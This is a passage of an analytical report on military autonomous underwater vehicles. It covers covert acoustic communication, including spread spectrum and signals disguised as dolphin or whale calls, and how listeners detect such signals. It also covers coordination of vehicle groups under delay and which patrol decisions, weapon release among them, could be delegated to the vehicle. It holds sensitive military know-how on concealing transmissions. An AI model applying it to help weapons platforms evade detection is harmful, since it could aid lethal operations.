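A receiver decoding $R$ bits per second needs a certain amount of energy for each bit. If that is ten times the noise power per hertz, a plausible figure for a modem, it needs

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{receiver}} \approx \frac{10R}{W}$$

The 800-bit contact report from the hypothetical patrol takes 0.8 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s. In a band 5 kHz wide, the receiver needs a signal twice as strong as the noise, while the listener can detect one about 1/17 as strong as the noise. The listener can therefore detect a signal about 34 times (15 dB) weaker than the receiver needs.

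If the report, sent at around 10 kHz, is just strong enough to decode 5 km away, it will be 15 dB weaker at about 11.7 km, assuming spherical spreading and Thorp's absorption formula. The listener can therefore detect the report at more than twice the distance at which the receiver can decode it, and over more than five times the area.

Absorption can help hide a short link. At 100 kHz, the same 15 dB advantage would let a listener notice a 200-metre link from only about 450 metres away. Low-frequency sound is hardly absorbed at all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) estimates that a listener could detect the 100 Hz hum of a submerged transformer from somewhere between 3 and 60 km away. Under its assumptions about spreading, a 15 dB advantage multiplies the detection range by ten. Long-distance links need low frequencies, so they are the hardest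 to hide.

These calculations assume that both parties have equally good water conditions and equipment. At sea, the listener might sit in a shadow zone, or in a sound channel that carries the signal much farther. Diamant and Lampe conclude that nobody can guarantee concealment without knowing where the listener is. Noise from snapping shrimp and passing ships causes false alarms in an energy detector, but it interferes with decoding even more.

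### Spreading the signal

Harbin's 100 km modem uses spread spectrum, which is also the standard way to hide a signal. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) describes sending a message over a much wider band than it needs, which pushes its power at each frequency below the noise. A listener who doesn't know the sequence the receiver uses can only measure the total energy.

Dividing the receiver's requirement by the listener's gives the listener's advantage, as a ratio of signal powers, for a message of $B$ bits:

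$$\text{advantage} \approx 2.7\sqrt{\frac{BR}{W}}$$

A vehicle can reduce this by using a wider band, sending data more slowly or sending less of it. The table shows the effect for a 5 kHz band, assuming the vehicle always uses just enough power to reach a receiver 5 km away.

| Message | Data rate | Time to send | Distance at which a listener notices half of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800-bit report | 1 kbit/s | 0.8 s | 11.7 km |
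| 800-bit report | 10 bit/s | 80 s | 7.0 km |
| 800-bit report | 1 bit/s | 13 min | 5.1 km |
| 16-bit code | 1 bit/s | 16 s | 2.7 km |

Only the 16-bit code gives the receiver a clear advantage. It could stand for one of about 65,000 prearranged messages, such as "probable submarine, sector 12", but it is too short to include any evidence.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) derives a general version of this limit, known as the square-root law. The number of bits a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of times it uses the channel, so hiding twice as many bits takes four times as long. The law also applies to spread spectrum. With the figures above and a listener as close as the receiver, the vehicle could send about 235 bits in 80 seconds and the full report in about 15 minutes. The 800,000-bit sonar image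 would take 29 years.

This is somewhat too pessimistic for the sender, because it assumes that the listener knows the band, the timing and the exact noise level. Ocean noise also changes constantly, so averaging for minutes helps the listener less than the formula predicts. Other practical problems favour the listener. Diamant and Lampe note that usable bandwidth is often only a few kilohertz, and that the receiver needs extra signals to synchronise and estimate the echoes, which give the listener more to detect. Their review also covers detectors that look for the regular structure of a spread signal instead of its energy. Casari, Neasham and colleagues (2023) add in *Acoustic projectors make covert bioacoustic chirplet signals discoverable* that the band is narrow enough for an opponent to find the spreading sequence by trying every possibility.

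One sea experiment in Diamant and Lampe's review achieved up to 78 bits per second with a signal 17 dB weaker than the noise. At that rate, the contact report takes about ten seconds to send. An ideal energy detector beside the receiver, measuring a 5 kHz band, would need about seven seconds to detect the signal.

### Signals disguised as animals or noise

Engineers can disguise a signal as an animal sound instead of hiding it below the noise. *Bionic Covert Underwater Acoustic Communication Based on Time–Frequency Contour* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Zhejiang University, takes this approach. The goal is for an opponent to hear the signal but dismiss it. Because the signal does not have to be faint, the intended receiver can decode it more easily.

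Harbin Engineering University has done much of the Chinese work on concealed signals. In one method, the time between recorded dolphin clicks encodes the bits, and a whistle marks the start of the message. The university's engineers tested it in Lianhua Lake, in north-eastern China, in 2012. They later built a small modem for divers and UUVs that uses stored dolphin calls. *Dolphin Sounds-Inspired Covert Underwater Acoustic Communication and Micro-Modem* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) reports fewer than one wrong bit in 100,000 for the modem's coding, but only in simulation.

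Another method puts the bits into the whistle itself. A dolphin's whistle is a tone whose pitch rises and falls along a smooth curve $f_w(t)$. The modem adds a small wobble that carries the data:

$$f(t) = f_w(t) + \Delta f \cdot S(t)$$

Here $S(t)$ is a wave between −1 and 1 that represents the bits, and $\Delta f$ is the size of the wobble in hertz. A smaller wobble sounds more like the original whistle but is harder to decode. *Automatic recognition of frequency-modulated bionic underwater acoustic communication signals mimicking dolphin whistles* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two Harbin versions, one with a smooth wobble and the other with a square wobble. The smooth version worked over 8.4 km at sea with almost no errors when each symbol lasted more than 50 milliseconds.

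The table also includes an earlier Harbin design that builds copies of a whistle out of short chirps, from *Biologically inspired covert underwater acoustic communication by mimicking dolphin whistles*. The click figures come from a summary in Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020), *Camouflage Covert Communication in Air by Imitating Cricket's Sound*.

| Harbin design | Test site | Distance | Speed | Wrong bits | Basis for the disguise |
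|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals between clicks | Lake | 2 km | 37 bit/s | About 1 in 10,000 | Recorded dolphin calls |
| Whistle made of chirps | Sea | 5.5 km | At most 50 chirps/s | Under 1 in 1,000 | Copies of a real whistle |
| Whistle with smooth wobble | Sea | 8.4 km | Under 20 symbols/s | Almost none | Correlation above 0.98 with a real whistle |

Whale calls carry farther because they are lower-pitched. Jiang and colleagues also describe a Harbin design that hides a spread-spectrum signal under a loud whale call, with two wrong bits in 10,000 over 40 km, though again only in simulation. Their group at Tianjin University has built messages from recorded whale pulses and proposed using sperm whale calls to disguise active sonar. The cricket study, which tests the same idea in air for soldiers in a jungle, acknowledges money from an "equipment pre-research" fund. In China that term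 normally refers to military research, whereas work on ordinary modems is funded mostly by civilian grants.

The sea's background noise can also disguise a signal. In *Covert Underwater Acoustic Communication Using Marine Ambient Noise Without Detectable Features*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) take a recording of ocean noise, divide it symmetrically, rotate the phase by an amount that represents the data, and reverse part of the signal in time. The receiver repeats the operation and does not need to know which recording the sender used, so every message can use a different one. In simulation and at sea, about five bits in 10,000 were wrong when the signal was 4 dB weaker than the noise.

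A signal at −4 dB is not especially faint. Diamant and Lampe cite one proposed standard under which a signal counts as hard to detect only if it reaches the receiver at least 8 dB below the noise. At −4 dB, an ideal energy detector would detect a 5 kHz signal in about 17 milliseconds. The method therefore depends on the opponent mistaking the extra sound for rain or a distant ship. An opponent who knew the method could also look for the symmetry the receiver relies on.

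### How well the disguises hold up

Correlation is a weak measure of concealment. It compares the pitch curve of the disguised signal with that of a real whistle, and a score of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. But a whistle can sweep across several kilohertz, and that sweep largely determines the score. If the whistle's pitch has a standard deviation of 2 kHz, adding a regular square-wave wobble of 200 Hz lowers the correlation only to about 0.995. Another Harbin design also uses a measure based on how hearing groups pitches, which is closer to what a sonar operator would notice.

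The test by Liu Yanan and colleagues shows that a machine can use differences that barely affect correlation, although the test had a different purpose. Their two kinds of disguised whistle correlate with each other at above 0.995 when the wobble is under 200 Hz. Yet a classifier told them apart about 95% of the time when the wobble was 100 Hz or more and the signal was stronger than the noise. The team measured the echoes over 1,220 metres of Qiandao Lake, in eastern China, and applied them to the test signals. The classifier was choosing between two kinds of fake whistle, so the result doesn't show that it could tell a fake from a real dolphin's whistle.

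A South Korean defence agency used a more demanding test. In *The Long-Range Biomimetic Covert Communication Method Mimicking Large Whale* (Ahn, Do and Kim, 2022), a machine-learning classifier classified the agency's signals as real whale calls. But an opponent may have a better classifier, trained on local recordings.

The disguise also has to suit the location. Mishali, Casari and Diamant explain in *Interception of bio-mimicking underwater acoustic communications signals* that the method relies on listeners being used to hearing the animal in that area. Sperm whales hunt in deep water, so their clicks would be plausible in the deep basin of the South China Sea but suspicious in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Dolphins are a better choice near a coast, but they usually live in groups, so one whistling alone for a long time would be odd.

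Repeated whistles are easier to identify as artificial. At 20 bits per second, the contact report needs 40 one-second whistles. Mishali and colleagues note that repeated patterns can reveal an artificial source. Unrelated calls can also reveal one, because successive calls from a real animal tend to be related, while the data changes each disguised call independently. Longer, natural-looking pauses would help, but they would slow the message further.

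The hardware may also leave traces in a copied sound. Casari and colleagues played recordings of five marine mammals through modems in an Italian lake and off Israel. The transducers smoothed the sounds, and a statistical measure of how predictable each signal was separated the copies from the originals. The orca call was the easiest to expose. But the team compared each copy with its own original, and at sea the hydrophone was only 1.5 metres from the transducer. An opponent several kilometres away would have neither the original nor such a close recording. Davidesco and Diamant (2022), in *Detection of Dolphin Whistle-Like Biomimicking Signals by Phase Analysis*, look for irregularities in the phase instead, but echoes can blur these too.

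Mishali and colleagues try to avoid this weakness by analyzing the echoes. A dolphin swims fast and turns often, so its echo pattern changes from one call to the next, while a drifting or slow vehicle produces a steadier pattern. The method needs only one hydrophone. In a 2023 trial on Lake Garda, the team sent chirps from a fishing boat, which represented a disguised transmitter when drifting and an animal when moving. When the moving boat travelled at three knots, the method detected 80% of the drifting transmissions, and 84% of the transmissions it flagged were correct. At two knots, only 61% were correct.

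The trial included no dolphins. The vehicle on the hypothetical patrol also travels at three knots. The researchers expect a vehicle to switch off its propulsion while transmitting, to reduce noise, but if it kept moving, this method might classify it as an animal. *Detection of sperm whale covert communications using deep learning* (2026) instead uses neural networks to detect signals disguised as whale sounds, but Mishali and colleagues warn that good training recordings are scarce.

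Direction finding is probably the most serious threat to these disguises. Mishali and colleagues say that an array could track the source and compare its movement with a dolphin's. They consider an array too complicated for a simple listening post, but warships and submarines already carry them. A patient operator would soon realize that a source holding a straight course at three knots and never surfacing to breathe is not a dolphin. A sender can add artificial echoes to confuse the tracking, but this may make its own message harder to decode.

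### What a silent vehicle can still ask

The disguised links tested so far could carry a contact report over a few kilometres. At 37 bits per second, an 800-bit report would take about 22 seconds, plus any pauses needed to make the signal sound natural. The sonar image would take six hours, so a concealed link could carry a question and a yes-or-no answer but not the image as evidence.

Vehicles very close together may have quieter options. Chen (2026), in *Hydrodynamic Whispering*, simulates a link that uses the small pressure changes around a vibrating object. These changes fade quickly with distance, so the link would not help a vehicle contact a commander. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) treats communication among AUVs as a trade-off in which each message helps the group find a target but increases the risk of exposure.

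The need to stay silent is therefore a reason for autonomy separate from limits on data rate and range. A better modem can raise the data rate, and more gateways can bring the vehicle within range, but an opponent can still hear it transmit. A navy that wants its vehicle to remain hidden for ten days has to let it handle fishing nets, currents and route changes without contacting headquarters, even with a perfect link. While the vehicle is silent, headquarters also cannot tell whether it has been lost.

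The argument for staying silent is weaker when the vehicle is deciding whether to fire, because launching a torpedo makes noise and may reveal the vehicle anyway. But asking a ship for permission first can warn the target. If the target submarine is 5 km away and the ship is 30 km away, the submarine hears the request after about three seconds, and the vehicle gets its answer more than 35 seconds after that. Whether the submarine's crew recognise the sound in that time depends on how well the vehicle has disguised it.

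## Coordinating several vehicles over slow and unreliable links

A group of vehicles can cover a longer patrol line than a single vehicle, or approach a submarine from several directions. According to CSET, Chinese research papers suggest the navy may use groups of small and medium AUVs to detect submarines in the South China Sea. Short endurance was an obstacle in 2021, when most of the Chinese vehicles CSET catalogued could not run for more than 24 hours without recharging or refuelling.

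Vehicles coordinate by adjusting their actions to one another to carry out a shared task. They don't always need to communicate. Engineers can assign each of the five vehicles its own stretch of the line before launch, so the vehicles don't need to exchange messages until the plan has to change. If one of them breaks down or detects a submarine, the others can respond only if a message reaches them.

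### Who decides for the group

Under central command, one station sends every vehicle its orders. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) describes a 2018 test of this approach with three small AUVs in the Charles River in Boston. Two operators in a motorboat moved an acoustic beacon and broadcast commands from it, and each vehicle steered relative to the beacon. One broadcast can serve any number of vehicles, but they all have to stay within range. If they also need to report back, they have to take turns.

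In leader-follower control, one vehicle follows the planned route and the others keep set positions relative to it. In *A Formation Control Method for AUV Group Under Communication Delay*, a 2022 study from Wuhan University of Technology, Chen, Guo and colleagues call the method simple and widely used, but warn that the whole formation collapses if the leader fails. They propose dividing a large group into smaller ones, each with its own leader, so that most vehicles exchange messages only within their own small group.

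In distributed agreement, which control engineers call consensus, no vehicle is in charge. Each one repeatedly adjusts a value, such as its heading, towards its neighbours' values until they all match. In *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray explain that a group with two-way links settles on the average of its starting values. The same rule can keep the vehicles in formation if each one allows for the intended spacing when it compares positions.

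Distributed agreement can still work after losing a member, but it depends on every remaining member following the rule. If a fault makes one vehicle keep its heading fixed, all the others gradually turn to match it, and if two vehicles keep different fixed headings, the group never agrees.

### A time budget for five vehicles

Suppose the five vehicles are within 5 km of one another, and each sends a 100-byte message with its position, course and speed. At 1 kbit/s, sending the message takes 0.8 seconds. It then takes up to 3.3 seconds to reach the farthest vehicle, and if another vehicle transmits before then, the signals may collide. If the vehicles take turns, a full round takes

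$$T = n\left(t_{\text{message}} + \frac{d}{c}\right) = 5\,(0.8 + 3.3) \approx 21\ \text{seconds}$$

Here $n$ is the number of vehicles, $d$ is the greatest distance between any two of them, and $c$ is the speed of sound. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second, about four knots, moves 41 metres during one round.

A report from the far side of the group is about 4 seconds old when it arrives and about 25 seconds old just before the next one arrives. By then, the vehicle that sent it may be 50 metres from the position it reported.

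| Vehicles | Greatest distance | Message | Full round | Movement at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 km | 100 bytes | 21 s | 41 m |
| 5 | 5 km | 30 bytes | 18 s | 36 m |
| 5 | 500 m | 100 bytes | 6 s | 11 m |
| 20 | 5 km | 100 bytes | 83 s | 165 m |

Shortening the message saves little time, because most of each turn is travel time. Moving the vehicles closer together saves much more, but the group then covers less water. These figures leave out acknowledgements and equipment delays, so a real round would take longer. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), which describes AUVs built for field experiments, gives the capacity of their acoustic link as 30 bytes every 4 seconds. Five vehicles sharing that link could each send 30 bytes every 20 seconds.

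Lost messages make the information older still. If 80% of messages arrive, as in the South China Sea glider trial, a vehicle receives all four of its neighbours' reports in only 41% of rounds. All five vehicles receive every report in about 1% of rounds, so a control rule that waited for a complete round would hardly ever run.

A position error of 41 metres hardly matters if vehicles are searching lanes 500 metres apart, but it could cause a collision in a close formation with 6-metre gaps.

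### A delay limit for agreement

Late reports can also make a group unstable, because vehicles responding to old information can overcorrect their headings. Similarly, someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe tends to turn the tap too far because the water coming out still has the old temperature.

A simple agreement rule for vehicle $i$ is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = k\sum_{j}\big[x_j(t-\tau) - x_i(t-\tau)\big]$$

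Here $x_i$ is the vehicle's value, such as its heading, and the sum covers every vehicle $j$ whose reports it receives. The delay is $\tau$, and the gain $k$ sets how strongly the vehicle responds. With a gain of 0.1 per second, a vehicle whose heading differs from one neighbour's by 10 degrees turns towards that neighbour's heading at 1 degree per second.

The network's Laplacian matrix describes who exchanges reports with whom. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a vehicle has, and each pair of linked vehicles has an entry of −1. For five vehicles that all exchange reports, it is

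$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 4&-1&-1&-1&-1\\ -1&4&-1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&4&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&4&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&-1&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any disagreement in the group is a mixture of patterns, and without delay each pattern fades at a rate of $k$ times one of the matrix's eigenvalues. For example, suppose one vehicle's heading is 4 degrees above the average and the other four are each 1 degree below it. The first vehicle's differences from its neighbours add up to 20 degrees, or five times its own error, so the eigenvalue for this pattern is 5. This is the largest eigenvalue in this network, $\lambda_{\max}$. The vehicles correct patterns with this eigenvalue fastest, and overcorrect them first when reports are late.

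The delay limit comes from *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), by Olfati-Saber and Murray. The group reaches agreement only if

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2k\lambda_{\max}}$$

With a gain of 0.1 per second, the five vehicles can tolerate reports up to 3.1 seconds old. Reports from 5 km away are 4.1 seconds old when they arrive, so the headings would swing ever more widely. The gain has to be below about 0.013 per second to tolerate reports 25 seconds old. At a quarter of that gain, the headings settle without swinging back and forth, but their disagreement takes about a minute and a half to fall to a tenth of its initial size, during which the vehicles travel about 180 metres.

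Larger groups are harder to coordinate. Cepeda-Gomez (2015), in *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue*, notes that the largest eigenvalue can be as high as the number of vehicles. When 20 vehicles all exchange reports, the largest eigenvalue is 20, and each round takes four times as long as with five vehicles. The gain would have to be about 14 times smaller, and reducing the disagreement to a tenth would take about five minutes.

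Using fewer links makes a group more tolerant of delay but slower to agree. If the five vehicles form a chain and exchange reports only with their neighbors, $\lambda_{\max}$ falls to 3.6 and they can tolerate 38% more delay. But the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which determines how fast the last disagreement fades, falls from 5 to 0.38, so at the same gain the chain takes about 13 times as long to settle.

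### What the limit assumes

The formula assumes continuous exchange over two-way links that all have the same fixed delay and lose no messages. It also assumes that each vehicle compares a neighbour's old value with its own value from the same moment, which requires accurate timestamps, and that the vehicle can change its value directly, like a number in its memory. A real vehicle has momentum, which generally lowers the limit. In one example calculated from Cepeda-Gomez's formulas, the limit is nearly a fifth lower for vehicles that control their acceleration and would settle without overshoot if there were no delay.

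Most of these assumptions fail for underwater links. *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* gives delay limits for agreement among vehicles linked in a ring. For a ring of five, the limit is about 5% lower than for a fixed delay if the delay varies but is always the same on every link. If each link's delay varies separately, the paper's guarantee of agreement holds only up to about a tenth of the fixed-delay limit. Delays vary separately when vehicles take turns transmitting, because one neighbour's report may be 5 seconds old when another's is 20.

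The limit applies to this rule and is not a physical limit on coordination. If a vehicle compares its neighbours' old values with its own current value, the simple rule remains stable with any fixed delay. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that the group then generally no longer settles on the average. That may not matter when the vehicles are agreeing on a common heading, but it would if they were combining measurements of a target's position.

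Vehicles can agree on a value even if their links never all work at the same time. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a proof by Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse that vehicles using a rule that updates in steps will agree if the links that work during each interval, taken together, connect the whole group. Two vehicles that never receive each other's messages can therefore agree through a third, although nobody can calculate the value in advance.

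### Predicting, sending less and tolerating loss

A vehicle can rely less on fresh reports by predicting where its neighbours are, which works well on a steady patrol but badly in a chase. The simplest method starts from a neighbour's last reported position and assumes that it has kept the same course and speed. If the neighbour turned by 10 degrees just after sending its report, the prediction is wrong by about 9 metres 25 seconds later. If it turned by 90 degrees, the error is 70 metres.

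Prediction also helps when messages are lost. *Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control* (2024) describes a leader-follower method that uses prediction to bridge gaps in contact. In simulation, this reduced tracking errors even when half of the packets were lost. Another method in the same review changes the size of the formation to keep the rate of packet loss constant. A group using it would move closer together in poor conditions, which might leave part of its patrol line uncovered.

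If the vehicles all use the same prediction method, they can also send fewer messages. Each vehicle calculates the position the others predict for it and transmits only when its own position estimate differs from that prediction by more than a threshold. Control engineers call this event-triggered communication.

Suppose the threshold is 20 metres, and a vehicle moves 0.05 metres per second slower than its neighbours predict. It reaches the threshold after 400 seconds, by which time it would have sent about 19 routine messages. If it turns sharply while travelling at 2 metres per second, it reaches the threshold in about 7 seconds.

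Event-triggered communication also gives an opponent fewer signals to detect. But unless each vehicle sends an occasional routine message, the other vehicles cannot tell whether a silent one is on course or has sunk. The method also misses errors that a vehicle cannot measure. If a vehicle's navigation drifts, the vehicle may calculate that it is on course and send nothing.

Another approach is to train the vehicles' software in simulation to cooperate with few or no messages. *Development and Prospects of Networking Technologies for Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review from Northwestern Polytechnical University, describes a group of UUVs pursuing a moving target. Their software learns by trial and error, using a method called MATD3. During training it can use information about every vehicle, but afterwards each vehicle can act on its own sensor readings.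 A vehicle can learn, for example, to block the target's escape while another approaches. How well this works depends on how closely the simulation matches the sea and the target's behaviour, and vehicles that exchange few messages have little chance to notice a mismatch.

### Sharing position estimates

The members of a group can also correct one another's navigation, which engineers call cooperative localisation. One vehicle surfaces for a satellite fix, dives again and broadcasts its position and the time of sending. A vehicle with a synchronised clock multiplies the sound's travel time by its speed to get the distance between them:

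$$d = c\,(t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{sent}})$$

If the receiving vehicle's depth is known, its distance from another vehicle places it somewhere on a circle. A second distance, measured from a third vehicle or from the same one after it has moved, usually leaves two possible points. The receiving vehicle's own estimate of its position is normally good enough to choose between them. A clock error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres, and a 0.5% error in the assumed speed of sound changes it by 25 metres at 5 km.

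Yu and colleagues cite Chinese studies including one from 2013 on groups with two leading vehicles and one from 2014 on allowing for communication delay. In groups with leaders, only the leaders need expensive navigation equipment or regular trips to the surface, so most of the group can stay hidden. But sharing position estimates can make them seem more accurate than they are. If vehicle A corrects its position using vehicle B, and B then uses A's new estimate as independent evidence, B counts the same information twice.

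Late position fixes cause another error because they describe where the vehicle was when the measurement was taken. Li, López-Benítez and colleagues (2026) tested a correction in *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency*. Their software stores the vehicle's estimated position at the time of each measurement. When the fix arrives, the software compares it with the stored estimate to correct the current one.

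In 154 simulated runs with position fixes that arrived 1.5 seconds late, this reduced the mean position error from 1.06 to 0.46 metres. Recalculating the whole voyage after each fix gave 0.45 metres but took over a hundred times as much computing. A delay of 1.5 seconds is realistic for a range of about a kilometre, since a 100-byte message takes 0.8 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s and about 0.7 seconds to travel that far. The study used one vehicle and an outside source of fixes, so it did not test whether several vehicles could correct one another's position estimates.

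### Chinese tests in simulation, a pool and the sea

The Wuhan study simulated one leader and four followers with a communication delay of 0.5, presumably seconds. Sound travels 750 metres in that time. The group kept moving steadily, but the followers lagged behind the leader and could not hold the intended parallel formation.

Even this modest result is doubtful. The network that Chen and colleagues print has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.5. With their gain of 2, the maximum stable delay under their formula is about 0.14 seconds. A simulation that followed the printed rule should have become unstable with a delay of 0.5 seconds, so the software may have used different settings. They also suggest stamping messages with GPS time to measure the delay, but a submerged vehicle cannot receive GPS and would need its own accurate clock.

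Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RG-SAPF*, tested three AUVs in an outdoor pool. Two escorted the third in a triangle with sides of 6, 6 and 10 metres as it travelled towards a point 25 metres away. The distances between them stayed within about a metre of the plan. The vehicles used ultra-wideband radio to find their positions and exchange data, and the escorts also used cameras. The radio antennas were presumably at or above the surface, so the trial supports the steering method but did not test it over an acoustic link.

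The strongest documented Chinese sea trials of acoustic coordination used the Explorer 100 (探索100), an AUV from the Shenyang Institute of Automation. Yu and colleagues report that several of these vehicles observed ocean features in 2019 and 2020 as a network linked by sound. Their table of projects does not give the number of vehicles, the delay or the share of messages that arrived, so it is evidence that the institute has used such a network at sea, but not of how closely the vehicles could coordinate.

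The same review reports that three of Northwestern Polytechnical University's Yongyi (勇毅) vehicles switched quickly between triangle and line formations in July 2021 and held each one accurately. The review's table does not indicate whether the test took place in a lake or at sea, and the reviewers were describing their own university's work.

| Chinese work | Setting | Vehicles | Delay and loss | Result |
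|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan formation study | Simulation | 5 | Delay of 0.5, no loss rate given | Group kept moving but lost its parallel formation |
| Suzhou-led navigation study | Simulation | 1 | Position fixes 1.5 s late | Mean error fell from 1.06 to 0.46 m |
| Shanghai escort study | Outdoor pool | 3 | Radio link, no acoustic delay | Triangle held to within about 1 m |
| Yongyi | Lake or sea, not stated | 3 | Not given | Changed formation and held it |
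| Explorer 100 | Sea | Several | Acoustic link, figures not given | Observed ocean features as a network |

Vehicles can operate in large groups without coordinating closely. Between 2017 and 2021, Zhejiang University led a project that built a network of 54 vehicles of three types, and in 2021 eight Sea Wing gliders observed the western Pacific together. Whenever gliders surface, people on shore can coordinate them by satellite, so the gliders don't need to exchange messages under water. The review does not report how many of the 54 vehicles exchanged messages under water, or how often.

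### Contact with people and contact within the group

Vehicles working as a group can need fewer messages to and from people than the same number working separately. If two vehicles detect a submarine, they can send their bearings to the leader, which works out the target's position and sends the ship one 100-byte report instead of two.

But contact within the group may increase greatly. If the five vehicles kept up their 21-second rounds throughout the hypothetical ten-day patrol, they would send about 209,000 messages. A lone vehicle might send none until it found something. To keep the group hidden, a navy would probably have to spread it out, assign search areas before launch and allow messages only when the plan changes. The group would then need little contact of either kind, but it could not hold a close formation.

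In the fleet described in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, the lead vehicle starts all exchanges among the AUVs, while a person supervises through a fixed acoustic beacon. At the time of the paper, that person could send only one command, to abort the mission. The engineers planned to add others, such as surfacing or going to a new position.

Staying in contact can also interfere with the mission. Cosimo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Norwegian waters in which AUVs detected that they had lost a link and moved to restore it. A vehicle that moves to restore a link while on patrol leaves its part of the line unwatched.

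The vehicles can make decisions such as changing routes and dividing up a search by messaging each other instead of a person, but they still need a person's approval to attack if their orders require it. Five vehicles that agree on a target have better evidence than one if their errors are independent. If they all run the same classification software, they may all make the same mistake.

An order to stop is also harder to deliver to a group than to a single vehicle. If the leader receives the order and broadcasts it once to four followers, each with an 80% chance of receiving it, the chance that all four receive it is 41%. Three broadcasts raise this to 97% if the losses are independent. Under distributed agreement, a vehicle that missed the order might also keep influencing the ones that received it. The software would therefore have to let the order override the agreement rule instead of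 averaging it with other values.

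## Whether poor communication makes onboard decisions necessary

A submerged vehicle that cannot reach anyone has to manage alone, so poor communication seems to force navies to hand decisions to the vehicle. That conclusion needs more than poor communication to support it. The full argument runs:

1. The vehicle has little or no contact with people during its mission.
2. Some decisions cannot wait until contact returns.
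3. Planners cannot change the mission so that these decisions never arise.
4. The vehicle can take these decisions well enough.
5. Therefore, people must give the vehicle the authority to take them.

Even if contact is scarce and the decision is urgent and unavoidable, a navy can make it before launch by setting a fixed rule, such as "surface if water gets in" or "never fire without an answer". The vehicle then only has to detect whether the condition applies. The fourth premise concerns whether delegation is wise, and a navy can delegate a decision even to software that makes it badly.

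The argument also depends on nobody being aboard. Crewed submarines have poor communication links too, so navies give the captain authority to make decisions. Poor communication is a reason to make decisions on board, but a machine makes them only if the navy has sent a vehicle without a crew. Some navies still think crews are worth sending. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French research centre Ifri, points out that Australia and Brazil are starting to build their first nuclear submarines.

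### Five decisions on one patrol

The vehicle on the hypothetical patrol may face five kinds of decision, and the argument fits some of them much better than others.

The argument that poor communication makes onboard decisions necessary is strongest for collision avoidance. If the sonar picks up a fishing net 50 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at three knots reaches it in 32 seconds, but sending a message to a ship 30 km away and getting a reply takes 40 seconds. Planners can avoid known fishing grounds, but not every drifting net. Stopping to wait for instructions is risky because a heavy vehicle takes time to stop and the current may carry it into the net anyway. Vishwakarma and colleagues distinguish long-range planning, which can use charts prepared before launch, from short-range planning, which responds to sensor data and has to run on board. Some of the controllers they review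 give strong safety guarantees but may make the vehicle less agile in tight spaces.

A vehicle has to respond to some faults, such as a leak, at once. Others, such as a battery that loses capacity over a week, can wait for the next scheduled contact. The bigger problem is that nobody is aboard to make repairs. With a perfect link, engineers on shore could diagnose a jammed valve, but they couldn't replace it.

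Yan and colleagues write that a large, fairly fast vehicle would need an average of tens of thousands of hours between failures, or even a hundred thousand, to work for months without one. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a voyage of $t$ hours without one is

$$P = e^{-t/M}$$

where $M$ is the average time between failures. For a 90-day voyage (2,160 hours), the chance is 12% if $M$ is 1,000 hours, 81% if it is 10,000 and 98% if it is 100,000. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend designing vehicles to tolerate faults and reconfigure themselves, using backup systems and onboard decisions. They warn that this adds complexity and cost.

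Surfacing after a fault may save a vehicle, but in hostile waters an opponent could then capture it. Furgolle expects navies to fit military vehicles with devices that aid recovery or destroy the vehicle. Planners could decide in advance where a vehicle should surface and where it should sink, but the vehicle would need an accurate estimate of its position to follow that rule.

A vehicle can usually wait for instructions before changing its search route. If nets block part of the route and the vehicle surfaces every twelve hours, the average wait is six hours, or 2.5% of a ten-day patrol. *Man-in-the-Loop Control and Mission Planning for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2024), a study from Harbin Engineering University and an institute of the aircraft maker AVIC, describes a system that revises a vehicle's task when communication is available, with a commander directing the vehicle through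 a mother ship. Planners can also load alternative routes before launch. Letting the vehicle choose its route is more efficient, and a bad choice mostly wastes time, so delegating this decision is reasonable but not necessary.

A vehicle that looks for submarines can't avoid classifying contacts, because its software has to decide which sounds are worth reporting. According to Furgolle, onboard processors can already classify targets, locate them by sonar and send the result in short text messages, although object recognition is less advanced underwater than on land or in the air. The classification can remain provisional until someone acts on it, but if the link is too slow to send the sonar data, the person who receives the message has little other information to check it against.

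Even when a classifier seems accurate, most of the contacts it flags as submarines can be false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of submarines and 5% of other contacts, and one contact in 200 is a submarine. Then only about 8% of the flagged contacts are submarines. Headquarters may have information the vehicle lacks, such as the route of a friendly submarine, so a vehicle that can't communicate goes without that information as well as human judgement.

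Releasing a weapon may be urgent because the target can leave within minutes, and it is the only one of these decisions that is meant to kill people. Planners can keep the vehicle from making this decision by ordering it to hold fire unless a person authorizes the attack, or by choosing an armed mission that doesn't require the vehicle to decide, such as laying mines. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *UUV offensive mine-laying marine environmental risk assessment and scheme selection*, used a simulation to compare the risk from sea conditions at different possible times for a mine-laying mission. People could choose the time and place before launch, although the mines would still explode without anyone's approval.

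| Decision | How long can it wait? | Can planners avoid it? | How well can the vehicle take it? | Who could take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | Seconds | Partly, by avoiding known hazards | Fairly well, in prototypes | The vehicle |
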